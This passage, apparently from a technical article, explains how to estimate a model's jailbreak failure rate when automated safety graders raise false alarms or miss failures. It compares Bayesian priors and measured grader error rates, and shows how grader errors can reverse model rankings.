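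Flor and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with classical ones on about a million simulated data sets. The Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage, while most of the classical ones fell well short. But the simulation drew the true rates uniformly from 0% to 100%, which matched the Bayesian prior and produced few rates near zero.

A good grader's false-alarm rate is also near zero, so the choice of prior matters here too. If a grader raises no false alarms on 200 harmless responses, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 1.5%, while the Jeffreys prior puts it at about 1% (1.92/200). Only the higher rate would be enough to explain all the flags in the example.

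Royer-Carenzi, Lorenzo and Pudlo (2025), in *Reconciling Binary Replicates*, advise against Beta(1/2, 1/2) for false-positive and false-negative rates because it puts too much weight near zero. They recommend Beta(2, 2), restricted to rates below 1/2, and keep Beta(1/2, 1/2) for disease prevalence, which corresponds to θ here. Their method is for noisy medical tests that doctors repeat on the same patient, with no perfect test to check against. An evaluator with labelled data for a good grader has less reason to expect large errors.

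The next table shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the grader in the example raises no false alarms in 200 checks, which has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰), and then flags 11 of 1,000 responses. Suppose also, for simplicity, that d is known to be 90% and θ has a uniform prior.

| Prior on the false-alarm rate | Upper 95% bound on f after the checks | Estimated failure rate | Probability that θ is at most 0.1% |
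|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.96% | 1.12% | 1% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.48% | 0.95% | 2.5% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 2.3% | 0.71% | 6% |

To get the middle row, we estimate how many of the 11 flags are false alarms. Under the uniform prior, the probability of k false alarms is approximately proportional to (1/1.2)ᵏ, where 1.2 is 1 + 200/1,000, and the mean is 3.5 false alarms. The prior on θ adds one imagined flag to the 11, so the estimate is (12 − 3.5)/(0.9 × 1,000), or 0.95%.

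All three estimates are far above the true 0.1% because the checks happened to contain no false alarms, and the Jeffreys estimate is the furthest off. A Jeffreys prior on θ makes a model look safer than a uniform prior does, but a Jeffreys prior on f makes the model look less safe, because the grader looks more accurate and more of its flags count as real failures.

### Measured error rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. The graders were the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to grade jailbreaks, and three small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. Wan and colleagues tested eight graders against one team member's labels for 1,040 responses to jailbreak attempts, and itemised the errors of four of the graders. The table converts both sets of results to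 counts.

| Labelled responses | Grader | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 596, of which 270 harmful | HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 (97%) | 52 of 326 (16%) |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 (65%) | 41 of 326 (13%) |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 (17%) | 3 of 326 (0.9%) |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 (6%) | 2 of 326 (0.6%) |
| 1,040, of which 48 harmful | Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) |
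| | Refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) |
| | HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) |

If a model's true failure rate were 0.1% and these error rates held, over 90% of the flags from each grader in the table would be false alarms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked a newer combination of three GPT-5.4-mini graders on 600 labelled responses. It had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks.

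The HarmBench classifier's false-alarm rate is 16% in one data set and 0.6% in the other, which Wan and colleagues labelled. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), it was 26.8%, largely because of 100 benign examples. Most of the responses in Wan and colleagues' data set were easy to grade, and all eight graders agreed that 918 of them were harmless. The 0.6% is therefore probably the best guide to a model that refuses nearly everything. Even refusals can cause false alarms, though. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 refusals by Llama-3, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

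An evaluator can allow for this variation with a hierarchical model of the grader's error rates, but that model needs its own priors. When Gelman and Carpenter let the antibody test's error rates vary between studies, the upper end of the interval rose to 16% under weak priors on the variation and 2.1% under stronger ones. They had only three studies of the detection rate, too few to show how much it varied.

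Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% on data in which 45% of responses were harmful. If only 0.1% of responses were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 16.0% of responses, and Gao's correction would lower this only to 13.4%. Precision depends on how common failures are, so an evaluator can't use the same figure for a much safer model.

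*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) shows how low a grader's precision can be. Of 6,642 responses that an initial grader had flagged as harmful, people rated 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count such an attack as successful if the grader flags any response. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses.

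Grader errors can also reverse a ranking. Wan and colleagues' human labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% versus 3.5%).

The standard correction doesn't fix this if it uses the same error rates for both models. With the HarmBench classifier's pooled rates from the table, the corrected figures are 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, which are further apart than the uncorrected ones. The classifier detected 17 of Llama-2's 22 failures but only 10 of Llama-3's 26, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labelled responses across models assumes that the grader behaves the same way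 on each model.

### More tests, a better grader or another prior

The next table uses the example with 11 flags to show which change would help most. The first row uses uniform priors on θ and f, and each later row makes one change. The counts are close to what an evaluator would expect if the true failure rate were 0.1%.

| Change | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| None: 11 flags in 1,000 tests, no false alarms in 200 checks | 0.95% |
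| Jeffreys prior on f | 1.12% |
| Jeffreys prior on θ | 0.74% |
| 10,000 tests, with 109 flags | 0.8% |
| 2,000 checks of the grader, with 20 false alarms | 0.44% |
| Better grader with f = 0.1%, which flags two responses | 0.24% |
| People read the 11 flagged responses and confirm one failure | 0.22% |

Running ten times as many tests hardly helps, because false alarms increase along with real failures and 200 checks are too few to separate them. Reading the flagged responses helps most and takes only 11 more human labels. Tests with many flags need more human labels, and automated grades are a weak substitute. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) calculated that distinguishing two systems two percentage points apart takes 5,000 human ratings. Adding 10,000 ratings from an automated grader that is right 70% of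 the time only reduces that number to 2,500.

The prior on f matters much less when flags are common. If the grader flagged 200 of the 1,000 responses, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior on f would move the 22% estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points. More tests would then be useful, because most of the flags would mark real failures.

If the grader flags nothing, it has raised no false alarms, but it may have missed failures. If it detects a known fraction d of failures, n unflagged responses give about as much evidence as d · n responses checked by a perfect grader, so the upper bound under the uniform prior rises from roughly 3/n to 3/(d · n). If d is below about 64%, ignoring the missed failures lowers the bound by more than switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior does.

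To measure the grader's detection rate, d, the evaluator needs examples of failures, and a safe model rarely fails. Suppose the evaluator has no examples, d has a uniform prior, and the grader flags nothing in 100 tests. Even if false alarms are impossible, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 77%, because the grader might miss nearly every failure. After 1,000 tests without a flag, the bound is still 69%. Royer-Carenzi and colleagues' prior, which rules out detection rates below 50%, lowers the bound for 100 tests to 4.6%.

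Labelled failures lower the bound further without such an assumption. If the evaluator gives the grader 20 known failures and it flags them all, the bound for 100 tests falls from 77% to 3.1% under the uniform prior, close to the 2.9% for a perfect grader. The 20 failures can come from a less safe model, but only if the grader would detect the tested model's failures equally well.
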